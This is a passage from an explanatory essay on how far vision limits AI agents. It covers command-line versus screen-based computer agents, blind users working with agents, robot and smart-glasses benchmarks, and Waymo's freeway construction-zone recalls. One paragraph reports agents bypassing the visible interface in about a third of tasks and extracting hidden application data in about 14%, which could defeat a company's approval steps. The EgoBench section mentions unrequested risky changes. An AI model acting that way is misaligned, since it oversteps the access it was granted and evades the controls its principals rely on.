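These results would be hard to guess from how visual the work looks. Commands did well in visual design because a diagram file is largely a list of shapes, labels and connectors. One task was to draw a four-page diagram of a software system, with named pages and labeled boxes. Every command-line agent completed it, but every screen agent failed. In the runs examined, the screen agents failed because they ran out of steps with only part of the diagram drawn. In another task, every screen agent added four chapter labels to an audiobook, while every command-line agent failed because the skills couldn't reliably create a track for labels. The spreadsheet score fell by only two tasks after the repairs, which may be chance.

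Even with the extended skills, the agent failed almost a third of the tasks. A model that has a command for every requirement can still choose the wrong commands or combine them incorrectly.

Zhou and colleagues also rewrote the instructions for 176 tasks to tell the screen agent which menus to open and which buttons to press. With these instructions, GPT-5.4 worked about a fifth faster but completed only one more task, so its failures seldom came from not knowing the procedure. They could have come from trouble finding the controls or from losing track over a long series of actions, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

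The ban on editing files makes this comparison cleaner but less realistic, since a working agent can usually write code. *OpenComputer* (2026) allowed code in its test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which completed 73.0% of 343 tasks by screen and 67.2% with skills, shell commands and Python scripts. The command-line version was also much faster, at 141 seconds per task compared with 622. In the stricter study, the same model had scored 49.1% by screen and only 25.2% by command. The tasks differ between the studies, but the freedom to write code probably explains much of the command-line improvement.

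Code and tools have looked less impressive on tasks that ordinary users chose. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) had people submit their own tasks and judge the results. CoAct-1, an agent that combines screen control with code and software tools, was correct 41.8% of the time, compared with 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 working by screen. The researchers attribute CoAct-1's lower score to errors in choosing and using tools. This is weak evidence, because CoAct-1 received only 110 votes and the models date from 2025.

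Gu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 completed 71.8% of the phone tasks in the AndroidWorld benchmark from the command line. The best screen agent they could rerun completed 69.3%, but it used a much smaller model. An agent with no pictures can therefore compete on these tasks, but the difference in model size means we can't conclude that commands are better than sight.

All these comparisons except the one with users' own tasks favor work that has a text form. Software grades the results by reading the state of the phone or program, so the tasks leave out results that only a viewer could judge. Zhou and colleagues also removed tasks that suited only one kind of agent, and *OpenComputer* dropped programs that can't sensibly be operated by command. The studies therefore show how well text works where it is available, but not how often it is available.

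### A spreadsheet edited as a file

*OSWorld 2.0* includes many tasks that weren't chosen to suit the command line, and it let agents choose how to work. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and about 37% on the visible interface. GPT-5.5 scored zero on only 19% of the tasks, compared with 31% for Opus 4.7, and used about a quarter as many output tokens, but it finished fewer tasks in full. Each model had only one run, and the models differ in other ways too, so we can't tell from these figures which approach is better.

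GPT-5.5 did best on tasks with well-structured data and worse when a requirement appeared only in the visible workflow. In the purchase-order task, for example, it overwrote a protected row while editing the spreadsheet's XML directly. A modern spreadsheet file is a compressed bundle of XML, a text format that labels each piece of data.

Someone working in the spreadsheet program would see which rows were already full, and the program would block the edit if the row was locked. In the XML, the row is just a few lines of text, and nothing prevents the edit. Opus 4.7 worked closer to the visible interface and kept the workbook's structure intact.

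GPT-5.5 also received screenshots, so it could have looked at the spreadsheet, but it wrongly treated the file's text as containing everything that mattered about the document. It made the opposite mistake in another task, where the user wanted a Morph transition, in which objects move smoothly from one slide to the next. GPT-5.5 replaced the transition with a series of rendered frames, which may look similar but aren't the editable effect the user asked for. An agent may therefore need to check both the picture and the underlying file.

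Direct access also raises questions of permission. Agents running on the two models bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. The paper treats this as a safety problem. A company may build its approval steps into the interface, and an agent that bypasses the interface can miss or defeat those steps.

### What text leaves out

To find out how much phone work is possible without a screen, Gu and colleagues worked with language models to write command-line solutions for the tasks in two benchmarks. They solved 103 of 116 tasks in AndroidWorld and 101 of 117 in MobileWorld, or 88% overall. Most of the remaining tasks involved copying receipts from photographs, drawing freehand, taking pictures or recording sound. A few depended on information that appeared only inside an app, such as details in Google Maps or the total in a shopping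 cart.

The 88% is probably too high for an ordinary phone, because the tools for MobileWorld included direct access to the databases on the apps' servers. A shop's customers don't have that access, and neither would their agents.

Page layout is an intermediate case. Suppose a slide's file records that one box runs from 100 to 300 pixels across and the next from 280 to 480. A program can calculate that they overlap by 20 pixels more reliably than a model can judge it from an image. But the file may not record where the text inside a box ends, because that depends on the font and on how the presentation software breaks lines. The agent can have the software draw the slide and then measure the result, but then it is analyzing a picture, using code instead of a vision encoder.

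Arrows caused the same difficulty for *OpenComputer*. A diagram's file may list two boxes and an arrow without specifying whether the arrow visibly joins them. The benchmark left out 17 tasks because software couldn't fully check them from the application's state.

For many other results, reading text is a better check than looking at the screen. *OpenComputer* compared two automatic graders with human judgments of 120 runs. A program that read the application's state agreed with the human judgments on 113 runs, while a language model that used screenshots and the record of actions agreed on 95. In a screenshot, for example, it is hard to notice that two values have been typed into one cell instead of two neighboring cells.

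Photographs, scanned handwriting and video have no such text. An agent can use another model to describe a photograph, but then that model needs good vision. Text is enough for some map tasks but not all. A mapping service can return a route as a list of turns, but an agent may need the picture to tell which streets a shaded area covers.

### What blind users need from an agent

Using a computer without sight takes a lot of skill, even when text is available. In the A11y-CUA recordings, eight blind and low-vision people completed about 85% of 60 everyday computer tasks, while eight sighted people completed 99%. The blind and low-vision participants also took longer, at 211 seconds per task compared with 92. They regularly checked which window was active before acting and looked for confirmations such as "Saved". When something went wrong, they usually repaired the last step and carried on.

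Claude Sonnet 4.5 had much less of this skill. Its success rate on the same tasks fell from 78.3% to 41.7% when it could use only the keyboard. After a dialog appeared, it often kept sending commands to the wrong program. It also tended to repeat long sequences from the start instead of fixing one step. It still received screenshots, so its failures are better evidence of trouble with keyboard navigation than of the effects of lacking vision.

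In *Are We There Yet?* (September 2026), Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues gave eight blind screen-reader users an agent to use in their own work for three weeks. The participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 Windows programs, and GPT-5 completed 52.5% of them. Four other models later attempted the same commands and completed between 37.9% and 48.5%.

The agents received a text tree of the interface as well as screenshots, so the study doesn't test agents without sight. It does show that adding text leaves many problems unsolved. In 147 of GPT-5's 597 failures, the model took an action that didn't match the current interface, for example by naming a control that didn't exist. In 128 failures, it didn't find a control behind a menu or dialog. When a user asked for a 15-by-15 table, agents stopped at the edge of the small grid that Word shows first, instead of opening the option for larger tables.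 Reading the tree more accurately might not have helped, because the tree may not list a dialog's contents until the dialog is open.

Some errors came later in the task. An agent changed the font but did not set the requested size, or selected PDF export for a document but never pressed Save. In one run, an agent asked for a new Excel sheet kept adding more. A sighted person would probably notice the extra sheets, but a blind user depends more on what the agent reports. Participants wanted the agent to ask before doing anything important or hard to undo. Some also avoided banking and other sensitive tasks, or stopped delegating a type of task after repeated failures, so the success rates cover only tasks participants were willing to delegate.

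Participants sometimes wanted the agent to explain charts, page layouts and unfamiliar dialogs instead of doing the job for them. They are experienced users of text-based tools, but they also wanted a reliable description of what the screen showed. An agent with poor vision would be least useful to them for these explanations.

### Is software being rebuilt for agents?

An agent without sight could probably do most work on files, databases, system settings, email, calendars and program code, if it had permission and a complete set of commands. It could also fill in forms on well-labeled websites. It could make a report, a diagram or a set of slides, but something that can see would have to inspect the finished pages. It could do little with photo retouching, most video editing or software it can reach only through a remote desktop.

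Developers can change this division by adding commands to existing programs, and coding agents are making that easier. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent to give 16 desktop applications a command-line interface. Some programs, such as Blender, already accepted useful commands. Others, such as LibreOffice and GIMP, had scripting interfaces that the agent could wrap in simpler commands. Where neither was enough, the agent wrote new commands.

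The researchers then trained a small open model on 4,923 recorded tasks that mixed commands with clicks. On OSWorld, it scored 16.8 points higher with both commands and the screen than with the screen alone, and took 57% fewer steps. The training examples tended to use commands for precise or repetitive operations and the screen for anything that depended on layout. The researchers' software also had to refresh open windows after a command changed a file, because they could still show the old version.

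These results favor agents that use both text and vision, but they don't show that a coding agent can produce a complete set of commands without help. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 achieved full coverage only after reading the checks, and they leave open whether it could do so without them.

A common standard would also help, since Windows, macOS, Android and web browsers each describe their controls differently. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (Ramineni, Saksena and colleagues, 2026) proposes one based on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside software. The proposed standard has no prototype, and the makers of operating systems and assistive software would have to agree to support it. It also wouldn't label buttons that developers left unlabeled.

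Software is being rebuilt, but the evidence so far comes mainly from research projects and open-source tools, and mostly concerns programs that already have readable files or scripting interfaces. Banks and online shops have less reason to let a customer's agent bypass their websites. Many companies also run old programs that nobody is likely to rewrite, and an agent that has to use one through a remote desktop still needs to read the screen.

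## Is vision the obstacle for agents in the physical world?

A kitchen has no accessibility tree, so a robot has to use its sensors to find the mugs and check whether a drawer is open. It also needs kinds of information that an agent working on a screen seldom needs.

One of these is distance. Two cameras side by side can measure it, because a near object shifts more between the two pictures than a far one. With cameras B meters apart and a focal length of f pixels, an object Z meters away shifts by

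f × B / Z pixels

Suppose the cameras are 7.5 centimeters apart and f is 800. A mug 1 meter away shifts by 60 pixels between the two pictures. If the software gets that shift wrong by one pixel, its distance estimate is off by about 1.7 centimeters. At 4 meters the shift is only 15 pixels, and the same error puts the estimate off by about 27 centimeters. A robot can therefore start with a poor estimate and improve it as it gets closer, as long as it keeps looking.

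To grasp the mug by its handle, the robot needs to know the mug's orientation as well as its distance, because the handle may point away from the camera. The spoon it needs next may be behind the mug, so it has to remember where the spoon is or move to see it. A mug rolling at half a meter per second travels 5 centimeters between commands if the robot issues ten per second, but 2.5 meters if the robot waits five seconds for a large model to respond.

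### Planning the task and moving the arm

Some robots use a vision-language model to plan and call ready-made skills, such as "pick up" or "go to the sink". Others use a vision-language-action model to produce the movements directly. Such a model learns mostly from recordings of robots at work, and its commands typically have seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for whether it is open or closed.

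Many companies combine a language model that decides what a robot should do with a vision-language-action model that carries it out. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes robots of this kind from Google DeepMind and the robotics company Figure. Figure's planner responds quickly because it has only 7 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. Sharrock and colleagues infer that demonstrations such as unloading a dishwasher don't yet need a more capable planner, and that the part that moves the arm limits them.

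The two parts need different visual information. The planner may only need to detect that there is a mug on the counter, but the other model needs the position of the handle to within a centimeter or two, many times per second. A test of planning alone can therefore make vision look much less important than it is for the whole robot.

### Taking the pictures away

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EmbodiedBench*, tested this difference by removing the images. Their benchmark has 1,128 tasks in four simulated environments. Two environments contain household tasks, in which the model chooses high-level actions such as "find an apple" or "open the fridge". In the other two, it gives low-level commands. It either steers a robot through a room in small steps or sets the seven numbers for a robot arm. Two OpenAI models did all the tasks both with and without pictures:

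| Tasks | GPT-4o, with images | GPT-4o, without | GPT-4o mini, with images | GPT-4o mini, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, ALFRED | 56.3% | 58.0% | 24.0% | 31.3% |
| Household, Habitat | 59.0% | 56.0% | 32.7% | 36.7% |
| Navigation | 57.7% | 17.4% | 32.8% | 8.3% |
| Robot arm | 28.9% | 16.2% | 4.8% | 6.6% |

On the household tasks, removing the pictures made almost no difference to GPT-4o's performance, and the smaller model did slightly better without them. In navigation, GPT-4o lost 70% of its successes without the pictures, and its score on the longest tasks fell from 55% to zero.

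The household results show that a planner can do without vision if another part of the system supplies the information that vision would. When the model chooses "find an apple", the simulator takes it to the apple, whose position the simulator already stores, and then reports in text whether the action worked and, if not, possibly why. The simulator plays the role that an API plays for a software agent. A real robot would need a skill that could find apples in an unfamiliar kitchen, and that skill would require vision.

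In the arm tasks, software also did some of the perception by drawing numbered boxes around the objects and giving the model estimates of their positions. The model without images may still have received those estimates, which would explain how it moved anything successfully. With images but no boxes, GPT-4o's score on the basic arm tasks fell from 39.6% (19 of 48 tasks) to 27.1% (13 tasks). The models did better with images of 500 by 500 pixels than with images of 300 by 300, but 700 by 700 was worse than 500 by 500. Adding pictures from the two previous steps tended to confuse the models about the current state.

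Yang and colleagues also sorted 110 of GPT-4o's failed runs by cause. Perception errors made up 4% of the failures on ALFRED and 33% of those with the arm. Planning errors were the largest group in both, at 55% and 44%. But with the arm, "planning" includes imprecise movements, which they attribute to difficulty in estimating the right position and angle for the gripper. A model that puts the gripper three centimeters to the left of a mug may have planned badly or misjudged where the mug was. Counting all such errors as perception errors would raise their share from 33% to as much as 77%.

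GPT-4o dates from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. Newer models would probably score higher with images, but the contrast between the two kinds of task should remain because it comes from how much the simulator does for the model.

### Three rooms, in pictures and in text

A robot also has to combine many partial views to work out where everything is. *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated three-room apartments with 12 objects. The model had up to 20 steps to turn, look, and move to any object in view. It then answered questions such as where the chair is relative to the lamp, or what it would see from the sofa.

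Each apartment had two versions. In one, the model received a picture whenever it looked. In the other, it received text saying, for example, that a chair was "front-left and near". The text was always correct but gave directions and distances only in broad ranges, so it was less precise than the pictures. To test understanding separately from exploration, the researchers also had the models answer questions using observations collected by a simple program that turned around at each location and recorded everything.

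| Who answered, and from which exploration | From pictures | From text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, its own | 46.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.2, the program's | 57.1% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, its own | 57.3% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, the program's | 60.5% | 86.7% |
| People, their own | 96.4% | 86.7% |

When the program did the exploring, text instead of pictures would have prevented 62% of GPT-5.2's failures and 66% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Both shares are larger than any model's on the MATHLENS geometry problems. People, by contrast, did better with pictures, though only three took part, on five apartments in each version.

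Zhang and colleagues also had the models write down a map after every step, which shows what went wrong. The models scored about 70% on the positions of objects they had just seen for the first time. On the direction each object faced, GPT-5.2 scored 33.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 43.8%. Guessing among the four possible directions would score about 25%. The pictures were only 384 by 384 pixels, which may have made it hard to tell the fronts of distant objects from their backs. *Geometrically Constrained Agent for Spatial Reasoning* (2026) offers a more general explanation, which is that vision-language models are good at saying what a scene contains but reason about it in terms too loose for exact geometry.

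The maps also got worse over time. A model would place an object correctly and then, several steps later, move it to the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a known object's position stayed at least as accurate from one step to the next. With pictures, this happened 56% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 62% for Gemini 3 Pro. With text, it happened 68% of the time for both, so most of this problem remains even without vision. The models also favored what they already believed over new evidence, as with the extra stripe on the shoe. When the experimenters secretly moved objects, the models tended to keep the old positions even after looking straight at the new ones. This happened with text too, but was much worse with pictures.

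Finally, Zhang and colleagues gave the models a correct map, and accuracy rose to about 95%. GPT-5.2 scored 57% from pictures, 84% from correct descriptions of the same views, and 95% from a map that combined those views. It therefore lost about 27 points to poor sight and about 11 to combining and remembering the views. It lost another 11 when it had to explore for itself, because it tended to rush through each new door before it had finished looking around the room.

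### Better maps, but not always better answers

*Denser Input, Worse Agent*, a paper at ICML 2026, tries to correct both problems, poor vision and decaying maps, from outside the model. It starts from the same puzzle, that models do worse with pictures than with text even though the pictures contain more information, and identifies two bottlenecks. Models that work from pictures have trouble perceiving which way objects face. Models also have unstable beliefs, which drift from turn to turn at comparable rates with pictures and with text. Zhang and colleagues' figures support that comparison for positions but less well for facing directions, which stayed right over 90% of the time with text and only 62% to 65% with pictures.

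The proposed remedy uses several helper models to extract information from the pictures and stores the map outside the main model, where it can't drift. In tests on three frontier models, the maps reliably improved, but accuracy on the questions rose only for models above a certain level of ability. For the others, it stayed about the same or fell.

The paper attributes the difference to how many of the objects ended up on the map, which depends on how well the model explores. Suppose a model places 6 of 12 objects perfectly and never finds the rest. Its map contains only 15 of the 66 possible pairs of objects, so it can answer about 23% of questions about where one object lies relative to another. With 11 objects on the map, it can answer 83%. Better perception of the objects in view does little for a robot that doesn't look in the right places. A better vision encoder wouldn't improve the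 choice of where to look, though that choice is arguably part of seeing.

A simpler version of the remedy, prompting agents to work out a map, also seems to help. *MetaSpace* (2026) tests agents by changing a scene or instruction in ways that should have a predictable effect on what they do. For example, mirroring a room should turn a left turn into a right turn. Current agents made significant errors, but fewer when given this prompt.

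More frames, on the other hand, make little difference. *SpatialToM* (November 2026) showed GPT-6 Astra recordings of agents exploring a space separately, then asked what each agent would know and which objects both had seen. On matching objects between the two explorations, the model scored 50% with the full recording or two frames per second, and 35% with one frame per second or fewer. More frames didn't consistently improve scores on any other type of question. On one type, the score fell from 45% with the full recording to 20% at one frame per second, then rose to 40% at one frame every two seconds. Each type had only 20 questions, so the 15-point difference on matching objects amounts to three questions and may be due to chance. But the 50% score with the full recording suggests that combining views is still hard for one of the strongest current models.

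### Passing the butter

Simulated rooms are tidier than real ones. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock and colleagues had language models control a small wheeled robot in a real building and asked them to fetch butter. The robot built a floor plan using a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. It had no arms, so the test measures planning without the difficulty of grasping. The model could drive, turn, take photos, pick a destination on the floor plan and send messages.

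Each model attempted each of the six tasks five times. Three people, who didn't know the building or the tasks in advance, did the same tasks by remote control.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini ER 1.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages at the door | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which one holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 100% |
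| Notice that the customer has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the customer takes the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 67% |
| Plan a route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| **Average** | **40%** | **37%** | **30%** | **27%** | **95%** |

The people used the same camera and floor plan as the best model and scored 55 points higher, so the gap must come from what the model did with its inputs, not from the robot's sensors.

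Choosing the right package comes closest to a test of vision. The bag with the butter had a snowflake on it and a label about keeping it cold. Claude Opus 4.1 never completed this task, but in the run that Sharrock and colleagues describe, it saw the bag well enough to suspect it was the right one. When it tried to get a closer look, it turned too far, overcorrected, and gave up because it had lost track of its direction.

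The route-planning task shows that an extra sensor can help little if the model doesn't use it well. The lidar had produced an accurate floor plan, so the models didn't have to judge distances or find walls in a photo. They still repeatedly chose points along a straight line to the target, ignoring the walls. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Opus 4.1's 60% on this task to luck, because failed attempts sometimes made the robot drift around the corner.

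Sharrock and colleagues found no single bottleneck. Their summary of each model's weaknesses lists understanding images as a weakness only for GPT-5, although GPT-5 was the second-best of six models at identifying the butter. (Grok 4 scored 80%.) The summary is therefore a rough guide at best. The "customer has moved" task is also hard to classify. They treat failing it as a failure of social understanding, but a robot would fail in the same way if it never took a photo of the customer's empty spot, or took one and didn't notice that nobody was there.

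Poor vision caused the most alarming incidents. The models often couldn't tell stairs from ramps. In one case, the robot drove toward some stairs to photograph them as a warning to the researchers, and went over the edge because its control was imprecise.

Google specially trained Gemini ER 1.5 to reason about physical scenes, but it succeeded in only 8 of 30 runs, while the general Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that such training doesn't help much with this kind of work. The evidence is thin, because the difference is only four runs and the specialized model may derive from a smaller version of Gemini. All of these models are also more than a year old.

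### Understanding what a person is looking at

An assistant in smart glasses has to see the physical world but doesn't act on it directly. *EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,590 tasks built around short first-person videos from kitchens, shops, restaurants, warehouses and homes. In a typical task, a simulated shopper refers to a bottle of wine in the video, and the agent should add the cheapest sweet wine from the same region to the cart if the bottle costs more than $100. The agent has to identify the bottle, look it up in a database, compare the alternatives and change the cart. It succeeds only if it makes every necessary database call and leaves the database in exactly the right state.

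Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, averaging 35%. When the simulated shopper was cooperative, the model made 71% of the required calls but completed only 36% of the tasks, because a mistake about one bottle makes every later step wrong.

Liu and colleagues divide failures into five groups: badly formed commands, misperceptions, invented facts, faulty logic, and risky changes that the user didn't ask for. Misperceptions and faulty logic caused most of the failures. The success rates are consistent with this. Averaged over eight models, they were highest in homes (23%) and shops (21%), where objects are familiar or have distinctive packaging. They were lower in cluttered warehouses (13%) and lowest in restaurants (9%), where the agent had to read dense menus and then filter dishes by several conditions.

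The misperception group, however, includes more than poor vision. It covers any failure to work out what the user was referring to, from the video or from the user's words. It would include an agent that reads every label on the shelf correctly but picks the wrong bottle when the user says "the one I picked up after the red box". To find out how many of these failures come from poor vision, the researchers could tell the agent which bottle the user meant and see how often it still failed.

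### Why a dropped mug is hard to diagnose

Neither *Butter-Bench* nor *EgoBench* involves picking anything up, which is where Sharrock and colleagues think today's robots are most limited. A robot arm that drops a mug may have misjudged the position of the handle. But it may also have squeezed too weakly because it had no sense of touch, its motors may have moved it a centimeter too far, or its model may never have been trained on a mug of that shape.

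A vision-language-action model makes these causes hard to separate because it has no intermediate step to inspect, such as an estimate of where a mug's handle is. Researchers can still separate them by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a robot drops 40 out of 100 mugs. Researchers attach markers that give the software the exact position of each handle, and the number falls to 28. They then add a force sensor to the gripper, and it falls to 12. In this invented example, better sight alone would prevent 30% of the failures, and touch would prevent another 40%. As with the two-by-two example of reading and reasoning, these shares could change if the researchers added the force sensor first.

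A comparison with human operators, like the one in *Butter-Bench*, would also help. If a person can do a task by steering the same arm and seeing only through the same cameras, then the cameras, motors and sense of touch are good enough for that task, and a model that fails at it does so because of what it has learned. People already do many tasks by remote control when they record training data for robots. They often watch the arm directly, though, so their success is stronger evidence that the motors are good enough than that the cameras are.

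The *EmbodiedBench* results suggest that locating objects is a large part of the problem for general models, since numbered boxes around the objects helped both models tested. But GPT-4o still failed about 60% of the basic arm tasks even when it had the boxes and position estimates.

### Sight that is good enough for the road

Driverless cars show what machine sight can do when engineers design it for one job. Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas. Its cars combine several kinds of sensors with a detailed map that Waymo prepares in advance, showing lanes, curbs and signals. Cameras capture signs, signals and brake lights. Lidar measures distance directly, rather than inferring it from a picture, by timing the return of laser pulses. A pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has traveled 60 meters, so the object is 30 meters away. Radar uses radio waves, which get through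 rain and fog better than light does, and it directly measures how fast an object is approaching.

These sensors provide much of the information that general models find hardest to get from a single image. The car gets depth from the lidar, motion from the radar, and the road layout from the map, but it still has to recognize what the measured shapes are.

The safety record is good. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The distance was about 271 million miles. These figures imply roughly

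841 / 0.82 ≈ 1,026

crashes for human drivers and about 185 for Waymo, or one every 1.5 million miles. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, found a smaller but still large difference. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports.

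These numbers don't show that the cars see better than people. Many human drivers crash because they are drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone, so a car with slightly worse sight that always paid attention could still be safer. But the cars must rarely misread their surroundings in dangerous ways, or they would crash more often. The sensors, map and software are also built only for driving in places Waymo has prepared for, so a general agent couldn't use them for other tasks, such as unloading a dishwasher.

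### Closed lanes

Freeway construction zones have been a persistent problem for Waymo despite this record. In 2026, its cars repeatedly drove into stretches of road that workers or police had closed:

| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Phoenix area | On six occasions, cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones |
| May 18 | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between the cones closing a lane |
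| November 5 | US 101 near Burlingame | Three cars entered an active construction closure |
| November 6 | Interstate 280, San Francisco | One car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic |

The Washington Times (2026) reported the details of the spring incidents. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May, recalled 3,871 cars in June, and resumed freeway service later in the year. The remedy was a software update with no new sensors. According to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the recall notice, the update was meant to detect when a car was in a construction zone and keep it from entering one.

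It didn't work well enough, and on November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. Later that month, it filed two more recalls, described in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. One concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still working on a remedy, and the other intersections where a person is directing traffic.

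The official explanation does not make clear whether the cars failed to see or failed to judge. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account to the federal road safety agency, gives the cause as wrongly prioritizing the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone." Wrongly prioritizing other hazards is a failure of judgment. For example, a car might see that a lane is closed and move into it anyway to keep away from a merging truck. Failing to recognize the construction zone could be a failure of either sight or judgment.

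The spring incidents in Phoenix are the best candidates for a failure of vision. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that cars "did not recognize" the ramp-closure signs they drove past. Lidar and radar are little help in reading such signs, because a sign that closes a ramp can have the same shape as one that announces an exit. The car has to rely on camera images, as a computer agent relies on screenshots. But "did not recognize" could mean that the software missed the sign, misread it, or read it and didn't apply it to the car's own lane.

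In the other incidents, the cars probably detected the objects but misinterpreted them. Seven cars drove between cones, which would be difficult without locating them. Waymo says the November incidents on US 101 involved no collisions, although such closures contain workers, vehicles and equipment. The car on Interstate 280 tried to go around the patrol vehicles, so it had evidently detected them as obstacles. It seems to have failed to recognize that police who weave across a freeway want everyone to stay behind them. A car with sharper cameras would still have to learn that rule, as human drivers do.

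The mistake resembles the one with the floor switches in Victory Road, where Claude Opus 4.6 apparently noticed the unusual tile but didn't work out what it was for. The driver has to see the small orange cones and also recognize that they form a temporary edge of the road, which overrides the painted one. Waymo's prepared map may make this harder because it shows an open lane where the cones indicate a closed one, so the car has to prioritize what its sensors detect over the map.

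The cars might not have needed to see some of these closures to avoid them. The spring closures were planned, so a road agency could in principle have sent the cars a list of closed ramps. But a list wouldn't help when a patrol car slows traffic because of something lying on the road a mile ahead.

Before lifting the ban, the California department wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably both detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It isn't asking Waymo to say which explanation is right. The cars' records could probably settle that question, since they should show whether the software had labeled the signs, cones and patrol vehicles before the cars drove on, but Waymo doesn't appear to have published them.
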